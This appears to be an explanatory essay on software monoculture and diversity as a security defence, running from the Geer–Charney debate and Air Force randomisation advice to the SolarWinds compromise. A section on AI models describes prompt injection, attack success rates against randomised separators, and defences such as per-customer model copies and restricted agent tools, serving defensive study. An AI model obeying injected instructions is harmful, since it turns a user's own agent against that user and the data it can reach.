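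Cowan thought the true position was a little worse than that. The two systems probably share some design mistakes, so breaking into the second takes somewhat less work than breaking into the first. The defender has to keep the systems consistent and deal with their incompatibilities, so running both takes somewhat more than twice the work of running one. He argued that someone defending a single resource would get more for the money from firewalls, proper authentication and a secure operating system, not that diversity never works.

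Charney reached the same conclusion by considering what an attacker would do. He told the Associated Press that more use of Linux might create a "duoculture", but that this would hardly deter a sophisticated hacker. At USENIX he explained that an attacker could write one program that worked on both systems, or launch two attacks at once. Real diversity would take thousands of operating systems, and nobody could make that many work together. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, doubted that an organisation could find more than three suitable desktop systems, and called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

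Geer answered that greater diversity would force attackers to be more skilled, so there would be fewer of them. This is plausible for amateurs, who mostly knew Windows. But an intelligence service could manage twice the effort without much difficulty, especially as it can reuse the second attack on every other organisation with the same pair of systems. So diversity would do least to stop the professionals, the people Geer feared most. It might still help to expose them by reducing the number of amateur attacks, which he thought helped to hide them.

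Charney's best evidence was the Slammer worm, which infected fewer than 0.2% of the machines on the internet but disrupted the whole network with its traffic. If so few machines can do so much harm, he said, dividing them between two operating systems won't help, and the world would need millions of operating systems. A Google engineer in the audience agreed, saying that Google ran a mixture of platforms but an attack on Windows machines elsewhere could still swamp its Unix servers and use up its bandwidth. Ranum made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that three strains of corn are insurance against some diseases, but without a fence the deer will eat all three.

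Perry Metzger, who also co-wrote the report, thought Charney had avoided the question. According to one listener's notes, he asked whether Charney would really claim that using only Windows machines made anyone safer from worms. Charney replied that old, unpatched copies of Windows were bad and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most, but he did not claim that using only Windows made anyone safer.

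Avi Rubin, one of the academics who had declined to sign the report, moderated the debate. He asked the audience to vote on two statements, Geer's that monoculture is a danger to security and Charney's that the proposed remedy would do little about it. Felten reported in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* that a clear majority sided with Geer both before and after the debate, though Charney gained some ground. Felten attributed Charney's gain partly to his practice as a prosecutor and partly to the audience's greater familiarity with Geer's arguments.

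Felten voted for both statements, before and after the debate. He thought Geer was right about the danger and Charney was right that the critics had no convincing remedy. He most wanted real competition between software companies, which he suspected would solve the diversity problem on its own. This is more hopeful than his February analysis, since buyers in a competitive market would still ignore the risks they create for one another. Geer replied under the post that Charney had in effect accepted the danger and changed the subject to the remedy. He also complained that the format had not allowed them to question each other.

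### Total loss, or any entry at all

A small calculation shows why both sides could be right. Suppose an organisation runs one platform, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaching it in a given year. If he succeeds, he gets access to everything. Now suppose the organisation moves half its machines to a second platform, which also has a 10% chance of being breached, independently of the first.

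The chance that both platforms are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Adding a second platform therefore lowers the organisation's chance of losing all its machines from 10% to 1%, but raises its chance of losing any from 10% to 19%. The table also gives the figures for ten equally risky platforms, each with a tenth of the machines.

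| | One platform | Two platforms | Ten platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker gets in somewhere | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| Chance that every platform falls | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average share of machines breached | 10% | 10% | 10% |

On average, the organisation loses the same share of its machines however many platforms it uses. Diversity replaces a rare disaster with more frequent partial losses. Rich (2010) writes in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that diversity makes a catastrophic single failure less likely by adding to the number of things that can fail.

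Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether the organisation most needs to protect its data from theft or from destruction. Halvar Flake, who wrote attack programs, said in 2005 that he would welcome diversity in a target. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes his example of a company that keeps copies of its source code on a few computers around its offices. A thief would have to break the one system they all run, but could pick the weakest if they ran several. The post also gives the example of a worm that wipes disks, which would destroy every copy if the computers all ran the same system but leave some intact if they ran different ones.

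Geer and colleagues worried about total loss, meaning a cascade that stopped the country's computers. Flake worried about any entry at all, and so did Charney for much of the debate. As a prosecutor, Charney had dealt with spies, who may need only one way in and who stay quiet so they can keep reading. He thought monoculture was not really the problem in such cases.

An attacker can flood the network with traffic without capturing every platform, although the result resembles Geer's kind of disaster. One of Felten's readers imagined a world divided equally between Windows, Macintosh and Linux, in which a worm that captured any one of them could overwhelm the internet. The reader concluded that this world would be three times as vulnerable as one with a single system. That is about right with the 10% figure, since the chance of such an attack succeeding would rise from 10% to 27%. Felten agreed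 that modest diversity might make flooding worse, but thought it would probably help a bit against attacks that wipe disks.

The calculation gives both platforms the same 10% risk as the original one, which favours diversity. Schneier argued in 2010 that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert staff. Suppose that concentrating on a single platform would cut its risk to 5%, while two platforms stayed at 10% each. The chance of any breach would then be 5% with one platform and 19% with two, but the chance of losing everything would be 5% with one and only 1% with two. Two platforms would remain less likely to suffer a total loss until the risk to each reached about 22%. Poorer management is therefore a strong argument against a second platform for an organisation that mainly wants to keep secrets, but a weaker one for an organisation that mainly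 has to keep working.

The assumption that the platforms fail independently matters more. If the same stolen password opens both platforms, or both contain the same faulty component, the chance of losing both can be as high as 10%, at which point the second platform adds no protection.

### What each side had conceded by 2010

Geer had admitted from the start that diversity was expensive. By 2005 he also described monoculture as a coherent choice, though he still preferred to avoid it. He wrote that there were "exactly two paths": to embrace monoculture, because identical machines allow consistent management of risk, or to run from it to survive.

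Schneier's position shifted further, but slowly. In 2006 he told eWeek that the danger had grown since 2003 because Windows had spread to mobile and embedded devices. In 2010 he and Ranum revisited their disagreement in a magazine, where Schneier listed three flaws in the original analysis. First, computers are not as alike as the potatoes of the Irish famine, a point he credited Ranum with seeing in 2003. Second, the analysis understated the cost of diversity. Third, two operating systems or three makes of router provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. He now held that monoculture was dangerous and diversity important, but that protecting the existing infrastructure mattered more.

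Schneier conceded too much on the last of the three flaws. "In monoculture terms, two is little better than one," he wrote, adding that a mixed network is less secure because an attacker can go for any of its parts. That second point is about keeping attackers out, but the 2003 report was about total loss, and on that measure two independent platforms are ten times better than one in the example above. One reader of the copy on his blog, *Software Monoculture*, called two "vastly better" than one. Another recalled that his company had kept going on its few Linux and Mac machines when a faulty antivirus update disabled the Windows ones. A third agreed with Schneier and compared a mixed network to early aeroplanes that needed both of their engines to stay in the air, which made them more likely to crash than planes with a single engine. The comparison only fits an organisation that can't work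 unless both of its platforms do.

Ranum conceded very little. *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), by the security research firm Securosis, summarises his half of the exchange. He argued that attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years and the internet was still running, that people patched at different rates, that many systems were only loosely connected, and that the comparisons with living things were poor. Securosis agreed with his conclusion, but its reasons were that companies had become good at restoring their systems after an attack and that smaller software makers would have had just as many security flaws. The firm accepted that attackers would need more time for each system in a more diverse world, but thought they would get in anyway and that victims would be less likely to notice.

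Microsoft conceded more than Ranum did. Charney told the Associated Press in 2004 that people could learn something from the comparison with biology. At USENIX, according to the listener's notes, he said that diversity was needed, but he did not think two or three rival operating systems could provide it. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that the next version of Windows, Vista, would place key areas of memory at random locations, so that attackers could no longer predict where they were. This would give customers some diversity without buying a second operating system. Geer told eWeek that he felt vindicated.

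## The case for standardising and then randomising

In 2007 the US Air Force was requiring all new desktop computers to run almost exactly the same versions of the operating system and applications. Its chief information officer's office asked for outside advice on the danger of this uniformity. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report) of Cornell University held a workshop in Virginia on 30 October. The 18 speakers included people from the National Security Agency (NSA), Microsoft, Google and IBM.

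Birman and Schneider drew on both camps, advising the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and add artificial diversity. The monoculture would let experts set up every machine properly. Artificial diversity means automatically making random changes to copies of a program, so that the copies behave alike but one attack does not work on all of them. Their slides form the body of *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). In a later article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), they called the combination "a very sensible defense".

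### Three classes of attack

Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by who had created the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a weakness in how a user or administrator set up a system, such as a default password left in place. A technology attack, such as Slammer, exploits a design or programming flaw introduced by the software's maker. A trust attack exploits the trust one system places in another, as in the SolarWinds compromise, where agencies installed a harmful update because it came from their supplier.

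| Class of attack | Effect of a monoculture | Advice to the Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Fewer openings, because experts can lock down one setup | Go ahead with the standard desktop |
| Technology | More damage, because every machine has the same flaw | Randomise the copies |
| Trust | Fewer kinds of machine for an attacker to choose from | Limit how far machines trust each other |

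If 1,000 people each configure their own machine, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that all of them get it right is about 1 in 23,000. Experts who prepare one configuration for everybody have to get it right only once, and Schneier came to prefer a single well-guarded system in 2010 for the same reason. But any mistake the experts make will be on every machine.

Trust attacks weaken the case for diversity. In the earlier example of two platforms with a 10% risk each, the chance of losing both was 1%, assuming that a breach of one did not open the other. Military networks often consist of enclaves, groups of machines that trust each other more than they trust outsiders. If both platforms are in one enclave and trust each other completely, a breach of either exposes both, and the chance of losing both rises to 19%. Birman and Schneider therefore wanted the Air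 Force to redesign its enclaves so that each program and user had only the access it needed. They knew of no product that the Air Force could add to its networks to stop trust attacks.

They also expected attackers to adapt. A hostile government has no reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one works, so the attacks of 2007 were a poor guide to those that would follow once the Air Force had fixed its configurations. They thought a monoculture without added diversity would become more dangerous as its administrators improved.

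### How random changes stop an attack

Many attacks depend on details of a computer's memory that its users never see. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a user's name and stores the address of the instruction to run next a little further along. If the program never checks the length of the name, an attacker can send 120 bytes. The extra bytes overwrite the stored address, and the computer jumps to wherever the attacker chooses. The attacker must know how far away the stored address is and where to find code worth running. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, use the example of Slammer, which could infect 75,000 servers with one piece of code because the addresses it needed were the same on all of them.

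In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) of the University of New Mexico proposed making such details random. A programming language fixes what a program must do but leaves much else open, including where the program keeps things in memory. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs, usually make these choices the same way every time. The researchers called making them randomly "surrounding the box with noise", where the box is the behaviour that the language guarantees.

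They altered a common compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of eight, to most large requests for this kind of memory. The change stopped an existing attack on Linux's printing program that would have given the attacker full control of the machine. The two programs they timed ran about as fast as before. This was only a demonstration, since an attacker who guessed the padding after one name field would be right one time in eight.

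Microsoft built a stronger version, called address-space layout randomisation, into Windows Vista. Vista loaded system code into one of 256 possible places, according to ITPro Today's *ASLR Makes Vista A Moving Target* (2006). An attack that assumed the wrong place would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Microsoft's Michael Howard explained in *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista’s ASLR Implementation* that the company could have used up to 32,768 places, but this would have broken up the available memory and slowed the computer. He thought 256 was enough for a web browser, because he doubted that users would return to a malicious site another 255 times after it crashed their browser.

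Geer had described something similar in nature a few months before the workshop. In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, he wrote that honeybee queens mate with about 12 males, so a colony's workers are a mix of full and half sisters. These colonies catch infections as often as colonies with a single father, but more of their workers survive. All the bees still communicate through the same chemicals, much as randomised copies of Windows still run the same applications.

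### The limits of randomisation

The workshop's first reservation was that randomisation protects only with some probability. If a worm as aggressive as Slammer attacked machines with 256 possible layouts, using code that worked on only one layout, each attempt would be 256 times less likely to succeed. The number of infected machines would at first double about every 36 minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds, which would give people time to block the worm. But it would also crash about 255 machines for each one it captured.

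Birman and Schneider regarded those crashes as a serious problem and had no good solution. Randomisation can turn an attack that would have stolen or altered data into an outage, which is a good trade for an office that keeps secrets but a bad one for a military command that has to keep working.

Randomisation does not protect an enclave whose machines trust each other. If an attacker tries the same guess once on each of 500 machines, each with one of 256 possible layouts, the chance of getting into at least one is about 86%. The attacker can then exploit the other machines' trust in that machine without guessing again.

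Howard's point about the browser doesn't apply to a web server, which can restart automatically after a crash. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) broke into a randomised Linux web server in 216 seconds on average. They found that changing the layout more often added at most one bit of security, which at most doubles the attacker's work. An attacker trying N possible positions in turn needs about N/2 guesses on average if the layout is fixed, and about N if it changes after every guess. Shacham, who spoke at the workshop, and his colleagues concluded that on the 32-bit computers of the time this kind of randomisation did little more than slow down worms. Later 64-bit computers have far more positions to choose from, which makes guessing much harder.

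Attackers can also find out the secret instead of guessing it. According to the workshop slides, the record a program leaves after a crash might reveal its layout. Microsoft (2013) expected attackers to need a separate flaw that disclosed addresses before they could exploit its fully randomised applications. *N-Variant Systems* proposes a design that needs no secrets. The design runs several variants of a program side by side on the same input. The variants are built so that an input that takes over one will fail on another. An attacker who knows everything about the variants still has to defeat them all at once, but the owner has to pay to run them all.

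Randomisation cannot repair a bad standard. Geer argued in 2004 that shared rules were harmless if different programs carried them out. Birman and Schneider disagreed, citing web-based e-mail, whose standards let a message download and run code. If a standard permits something dangerous, every program that follows it correctly permits it too, even if the program's memory layout is randomised.

### What the workshop could not measure

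The advice to go ahead with the monoculture depended on configuration attacks being common. The participants believed they were, but had no figures. Birman and Schneider thought the NSA probably had figures, but its unclassified briefing did not settle the question. They worried that researchers without such data were choosing problems out of interest and might be working on the wrong ones. If most serious attacks in 2007 were technology attacks, the Air Force was giving up some protection before the replacement was ready, because Vista randomised the operating system but not most applications.

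There was also no measure of how different two systems had to be before an attack on one would fail on the other, so the Air Force had no principled way to compare a randomised monoculture with a mixture of products.

The Air Force was also considering "thin clients", simple desktops that leave most of the work to central servers. Birman and Schneider warned that nobody had yet connected hundreds of thousands of them to a few data centres, so little was known about the risks. Government employees who use a hosted AI model now depend on a similar arrangement.

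### Randomising an AI model

The advice on configuration applies to AI with little change. Pentagon employees have built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and any of them may have access to a file or tool that it should not. A few expert-approved configurations would give attackers fewer openings. Address randomisation still works on the software that serves the models, which is an ordinary program.

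The weights are harder to randomise usefully. An engineer can rearrange the internal units of a neural network so that the list of weights looks different but the outputs stay the same. This would not stop a harmful prompt, because the prompt works through the model's response to text, which does not depend on where any number is stored. To stop it, the copies have to respond differently to some text, and then they may also differ on legitimate work. Forrest and her colleagues could rely on a programming language to define what had to stay the same, but a language model has no such specification.

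Developers can more easily vary the text around a request. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, mark the beginning and end of untrusted text with a pair of separators picked at random for each request. An attacker who cannot predict the separators cannot easily fake the end of the untrusted part. If there are n pairs, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with probability p, the chance of a successful attack is:

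P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

For 100 pairs and a p of 5%, P is 5.95%. The 1/n term reflects the same kind of protection as Vista's 256 positions. The rest of the formula is needed because a language model may follow a hidden instruction even when the fake separator is wrong, whereas a program that jumps to a wrong address usually crashes. Adding more separators would never bring the risk below 5%, so Wang and colleagues also searched for separators that lowered p. In their tests, 1.83% of attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 and 8.17% on Llama 3.

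Newer attacks did better. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) tried one that combined disguised spelling with false urgency, and it beat the original defence on the same Llama model in 88 of 100 attempts. When they created new separators for every request, so that a leaked pair would be useless afterwards, the figure fell to 38. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same change reduced successful attacks only from 45 to 38, which could be chance.

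### Giving customers different copies

The closest equivalent to artificial diversity comes from research on image classifiers. When everyone has the same model, an attacker can buy access, experiment in private until an attack works and then use it on another customer. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) changed a model's parameters slightly for each buyer, without retraining it. One method adds bumps and holes to the model's decision boundaries, in different places in each copy, to mislead the attacker's search. In one test on traffic signs, only 0.5% of the attacks found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% for copies trained separately from different random starting points. The protection weakened gradually as more buyers pooled their copies.

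Google has put a related defence into production. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify attachments and send each to the right malware scanner, and Google had published the model's weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. The rate fell to 35% against a version trained from another random start, but attackers could regain most of the lost success by training many versions of their own and finding changes that fooled all of them. The team then trained a version that scrambles each file with a secret key before classifying it. Against this version, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

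All Gmail users still share that one secret version, so anyone who stole it could attack all of them. Nasr and colleagues were also unsure whether scrambling would work on harder tasks, where it might make the model less accurate, and a language model's task is much harder than recognising a PDF.

Some researchers have tried customer-specific scrambling on language models, though their aim was privacy. *AlienLM* (2026) gives each customer a secret code for the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The average test score was about 51 when each code had its own adapted model, and about 41 when one model had to handle five codes. A vendor would have to choose between worse answers and the expense of running many models. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of AI tool security, mentions giving each user a temporary copy of the model but calls this costly too. Ordinary fine-tuning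 is a weak substitute, since *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model.

Other work varies a model over time or makes it less similar to other models. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) prepares replacement versions for a vendor to deploy after a leak, so that attacks developed on the stolen weights work less well on the new version, but the vendor has to notice the theft first. *AnchorRep* (2026) trains a language model to represent text internally in a different way from other models, so that attacks developed on those models are less likely to work on it. If every agency uses that model, they still share its remaining weaknesses.

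### Committees, shared warnings and limits on trust

Several models can also answer the same request together, much as N-variant systems run several versions of a program. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of five to seven different models cut the success rate of one attack by 47 to 55 percentage points, to roughly 19% to 27%. The baseline was the most vulnerable single model, on which 73.8% of attacks succeeded. The improvement over GPT-4 and Claude 3 was smaller, since 43% to 46% of attacks succeeded on those models alone. Early results suggest that committees drawn from one model family gain less.

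Language models may make it cheaper to diversify ordinary software as well. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had different models write many versions of the same program in different programming languages, and concluded in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* that the differences could improve reliability. They studied accidental failures, and deliberate attacks may be harder to stop.

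Randomisation gives up one defensive advantage of identical copies. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of the same program watch for attacks and warn each other. The vendor of a hosted AI model is well placed to do this, because it can learn from an attack on one customer what to block for all of them. It can do so only if its contracts allow it to examine customers' traffic, which agencies with sensitive data may refuse.

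*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) calculates a distance between models from how they behave, which could serve as the missing measure of diversity. A defence developed for one model worked better on that model's nearest neighbour by this measure than on a random model from the same provider. An agency could use a similar measure to check whether two products with different names are really different, though a measure that predicts which defences transfer between models may not predict equally well which attacks do.

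Limiting trust in software has a closer parallel in limiting what AI agents can access. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) considers an AI agent that looks up records in a database shared by many hotels. If the agent names the hotel in each request, a malicious message may cause it to name the wrong one. Telling the model to use only its own hotel's records doesn't rule this out, because the attacker's text competes with that instruction. The paper proposes removing the choice of hotel from the tool, so that no prompt can make the model request another hotel's records. An agency could restrict its agents in the same way whichever model they use, but a misled agent could still misuse the records that its own user is allowed to see.

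## How the SolarWinds compromise reached federal agencies

In 2007, Birman and Schneider told the Air Force that they knew of no product that would stop trust attacks. In 2020, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, carried out a very large trust attack through a supply-chain compromise. It hid a program in routine updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the Texas company SolarWinds, and used the program to enter federal agencies that had installed the updates as SolarWinds advised.

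Much of the public record comes from two accounts, GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) and SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021). GAO is the auditor that testified about the worms in 2003 and has since been renamed the Government Accountability Office. The two accounts agree on the main stages, but neither establishes how the SVR first got in.

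### The break-in and the altered updates

The SVR was inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. Investigators first dated the activity to September of that year, but SolarWinds later found that the intruders had been using stolen log-in details for at least nine months before October 2019. TechTarget reported the revised date in May 2021. Several accounts still give the September date, including GAO's summary *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), which predates the revision. The SVR therefore spent nearly two years in the company's systems before anyone noticed, about eight months longer than first thought.

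SolarWinds said the intruders likely got in by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, repeatedly guessing passwords, or tricking an employee with a message. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. If the company's own assessment is right, better patching at SolarWinds would not have kept the SVR out. The intruders then read some employees' e-mail and copied files that SolarWinds believes contained the source code of Orion and other products.

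In October 2019 the SVR tried adding test code to Orion. The real tampering began on 20 February 2020, according to a New York State regulator's report that the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* summarises. Investigators later named the hidden program SUNBURST.

The SVR inserted SUNBURST during Orion's build, the automated process that turns source code into the files customers install. It did this with a second program, which ran on the build system. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers had written and stored was unchanged, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong.

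SolarWinds then signed the finished files. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file comes from its supplier and has not changed since it was signed. The SVR had altered the updates before SolarWinds signed them, so they passed the check. Customers could download them from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds found no trace of SUNBURST in its more than 70 other products.

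After a customer installed the update, SUNBURST did nothing for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the machine and contacted a server that the SVR controlled, using traffic that resembled Orion's own. The security company FireEye found that SUNBURST also shut itself down if it seemed to be running on a security researcher's test machine. An agency that tested the update on a spare computer for ten days would have seen nothing unusual.

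### Why Orion held so much privilege

Orion shows administrators whether the devices and applications on a network are working, and lets them change the devices' settings. To do this it needs access to the devices, often through accounts with extensive rights. Administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" for this reason, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies defend their networks. Whoever controlled Orion could use its accounts wherever the rest of the network trusted them.

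At the organisations it cared about, the SVR moved from Orion to the systems that manage identity. A hosted e-mail service often relies on the employer's identity system to check an employee's login and send a signed token confirming who the person is. In some intrusions the SVR stole the key that signs these tokens, so it could issue tokens in other people's names that the e-mail service would accept. CISA also saw the intruders add their own credentials to existing applications in Microsoft's cloud, which let them collect data while leaving little trace.

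These steps made the intruders very hard to remove, because Russian intelligence could keep reading an agency's e-mail even after the agency switched off Orion. CISA saw the intruders target mailboxes including those of IT staff and security incident responders, so the SVR might have been able to follow the efforts to expel it.

ProPublica reported that the intruders used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to a whistleblower, Microsoft had long known of the flaw and refused to fix it. Microsoft did not dispute this account but said it takes all security issues seriously. If the whistleblower is right, the damage depended on two suppliers, because SolarWinds provided a way into the network and the flaw in Microsoft's product helped the SVR go further.

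### From 18,000 downloads to about a hundred victims

About 18,000 organisations downloaded the altered update, and the SVR went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave these government figures at a press conference on 17 February 2021 (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). SolarWinds later put the number of affected customers lower, at fewer than 100 (The Record, *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*).

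| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | 300,000 | The Record |
| Customers that downloaded an altered update | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Organisations that the SVR exploited further | 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House, February 2021 |
| Customers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, May 2021 |

The counts in the last two rows differ slightly. SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST, while the government may have included some that the SVR entered by other means. SolarWinds also had a commercial interest in a low number, and it estimated that number from a sample of internet address look-ups, without inspecting every customer. Both counts are close to a hundred, or fewer than one in 150 of the organisations that downloaded the update.

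SolarWinds gave three reasons for the difference. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet connection, so SUNBURST could not contact the SVR. The SVR took an interest in very few of the rest. GAO described those few as customers of high intelligence value and said the main purpose was espionage. A spy also has a practical reason to be selective, since each additional break-in raises the risk of detection.

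The official count of nine agencies may be too low. GAO collected reports from 23 large civilian agencies (the Pentagon did not have to report to CISA). Eleven said they had run an affected version of Orion on their networks and had enough records to see what had happened. Six said their records were not good enough to tell, so they could not rule out an intrusion. Five of the 23 had noticed suspicious activity.

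### How another victim discovered it

FireEye, a security company that investigates break-ins, detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020. It traced the intrusion to Orion and told SolarWinds on 12 December. By then, more than eight months had passed since the first altered update, and no federal agency had warned of the compromise.

Neuberger gave two explanations for the government's failure to notice the compromise. The attackers launched the operation from inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies can see very little of private networks. Officials also could not see enough of the government's own networks, which she blamed on culture and limited legal authority. If the SVR had left FireEye alone, it would probably have remained undetected in the agencies for longer.

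Once FireEye had found SUNBURST, the widespread use of Orion became an advantage because every organisation that had it could look for the same file. SUNBURST also relied on one internet domain to receive its instructions, and by 15 December Microsoft and other companies had redirected that domain's traffic away from the SVR. This disabled the copies still waiting for instructions in thousands of networks at once, but it did not help organisations where the SVR had already set up other channels.

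### The emergency response

On Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA issued *Emergency Directive 21-01*, which required civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion immediately and confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. CISA knew of no other way to reduce the risk. It barred agencies from reinstalling Orion, even with a patch from SolarWinds, until it gave further instructions. It also told them to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised. Agencies had to give up a tool for monitoring their networks just when they most needed to search them. The directive did not apply to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

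Three days later the National Security Council set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The FBI led the investigation, CISA helped victims protect their systems and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated intelligence, with support from the NSA. In January 2021 the group said the attackers were probably Russian, and on 15 April the government formally blamed the SVR. The group dissolved that month, before some agencies had finished removing the intruders. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* warned that the SVR had created backdoors so that it could return. In August 2021 four agencies told CISA that they had removed the intruders from the relevant networks or still planned to, in some cases departing from its instructions.

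CISA let agencies use Orion again under conditions, once the NSA had examined a new version and confirmed that the malicious code was gone. CISA warned that some risk would remain. The SVR had spent so long with Orion's code that it was well placed to find other flaws that removing SUNBURST would not fix.

CISA also advised organisations that rebuilt Orion to install all later updates within 48 hours of release. This is sound advice against attackers who exploit known flaws, but prompt updating had also spread SUNBURST. Customers who update that quickly can't wait to see whether an update is safe.

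CISA closed the directive and nine others in January 2026 (Smith 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). CISA had concluded that the directive had achieved its objectives, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

The longer-term response was Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on 12 May 2021. It dealt with several of the weaknesses that the compromise had exposed:

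- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidelines on how software suppliers should secure and test their code.
- The White House budget office was to set rules for the records agencies keep of activity on their networks.
- Officials were to remove contract terms that stopped suppliers from sharing information about attacks with the government.
- A new Cyber Safety Review Board was to investigate major incidents, starting with SolarWinds.

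### Slow sharing, missing logs and unchecked suppliers

GAO found that working with private companies had helped the government learn the scale of the compromise and respond quickly. However, sharing information was slow because law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies held material at different levels of classification, and staff had to pass it on by hand. Two officials said they would have liked a shared channel other than e-mail. CISA urged victims to discuss their findings outside their normal systems because the SVR might be reading their messages, which was another reason to want such a channel.

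The second problem was missing logs, the records of who connected to what and when. Some agencies kept them for 180 days, some for 90 and some not at all. On 13 December 2020, the date of the directive, 180 days of logs went back only to 16 June, and 90 days only to mid-September. The altered updates had been available since late March, and SUNBURST waited only two weeks before first making contact, so even an agency with 180 days of logs might have no record of it. Twelve agencies gave GAO reviews of how they had handled SolarWinds and a separate attack on Microsoft's e-mail servers a few months later. Eight of them said gaps in their logs or network coverage had stopped them from responding quickly. In August 2021 the budget office set four levels of logging and deadlines for reaching the highest.

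GAO's most critical finding was about how agencies managed the risk from their technology suppliers before the attack. In December 2020, the month the compromise came to light, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted all seven basic practices it had chosen from NIST's guidance, and 14 had adopted none. The table gives the figures from *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, which GAO's Vijay D'Souza (2021) presented to two House subcommittees.

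| Practice | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put senior officials in charge of supplier risk | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Have an agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Identify and record the agency's suppliers | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Assess supplier risk across the agency | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review suppliers before choosing their products | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Set security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
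| Check for counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Eleven agencies said they were waiting for guidance from a federal council on supply-chain security. D'Souza rejected this as a reason for delay, since NIST had published guidance in 2015 and the budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. GAO made 145 recommendations to the 23 agencies. By May 2021, five months after news of the SolarWinds compromise, no agency had fully carried out the recommendations it received.

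The seven practices probably would not have stopped the SVR by themselves. A review before purchase could have looked at how SolarWinds protected its build system, but SolarWinds itself missed the SVR's tampering for months. A check before installation would have found a valid signature and no malicious activity. The practices would have done more to limit the damage. An agency with a good list of its suppliers could have found its copies of Orion faster, and one that had assessed the risk might have asked why a monitoring tool needed so many privileges.

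### The SEC's case and the review that never took place

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors by exaggerating the company's security and playing down known risks. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski et al., 2025).

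Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case in July 2024. He ruled that SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts were too vague to count as fraud. The SEC had also tried to apply the law on internal accounting controls to the company's computer security, but he held that the law was about financial transactions. He rejected the claims about SolarWinds' disclosures after the attack because the company was still investigating at the time and the SEC was judging with hindsight. He let the SEC proceed only on a statement about passwords and access controls on SolarWinds' website.

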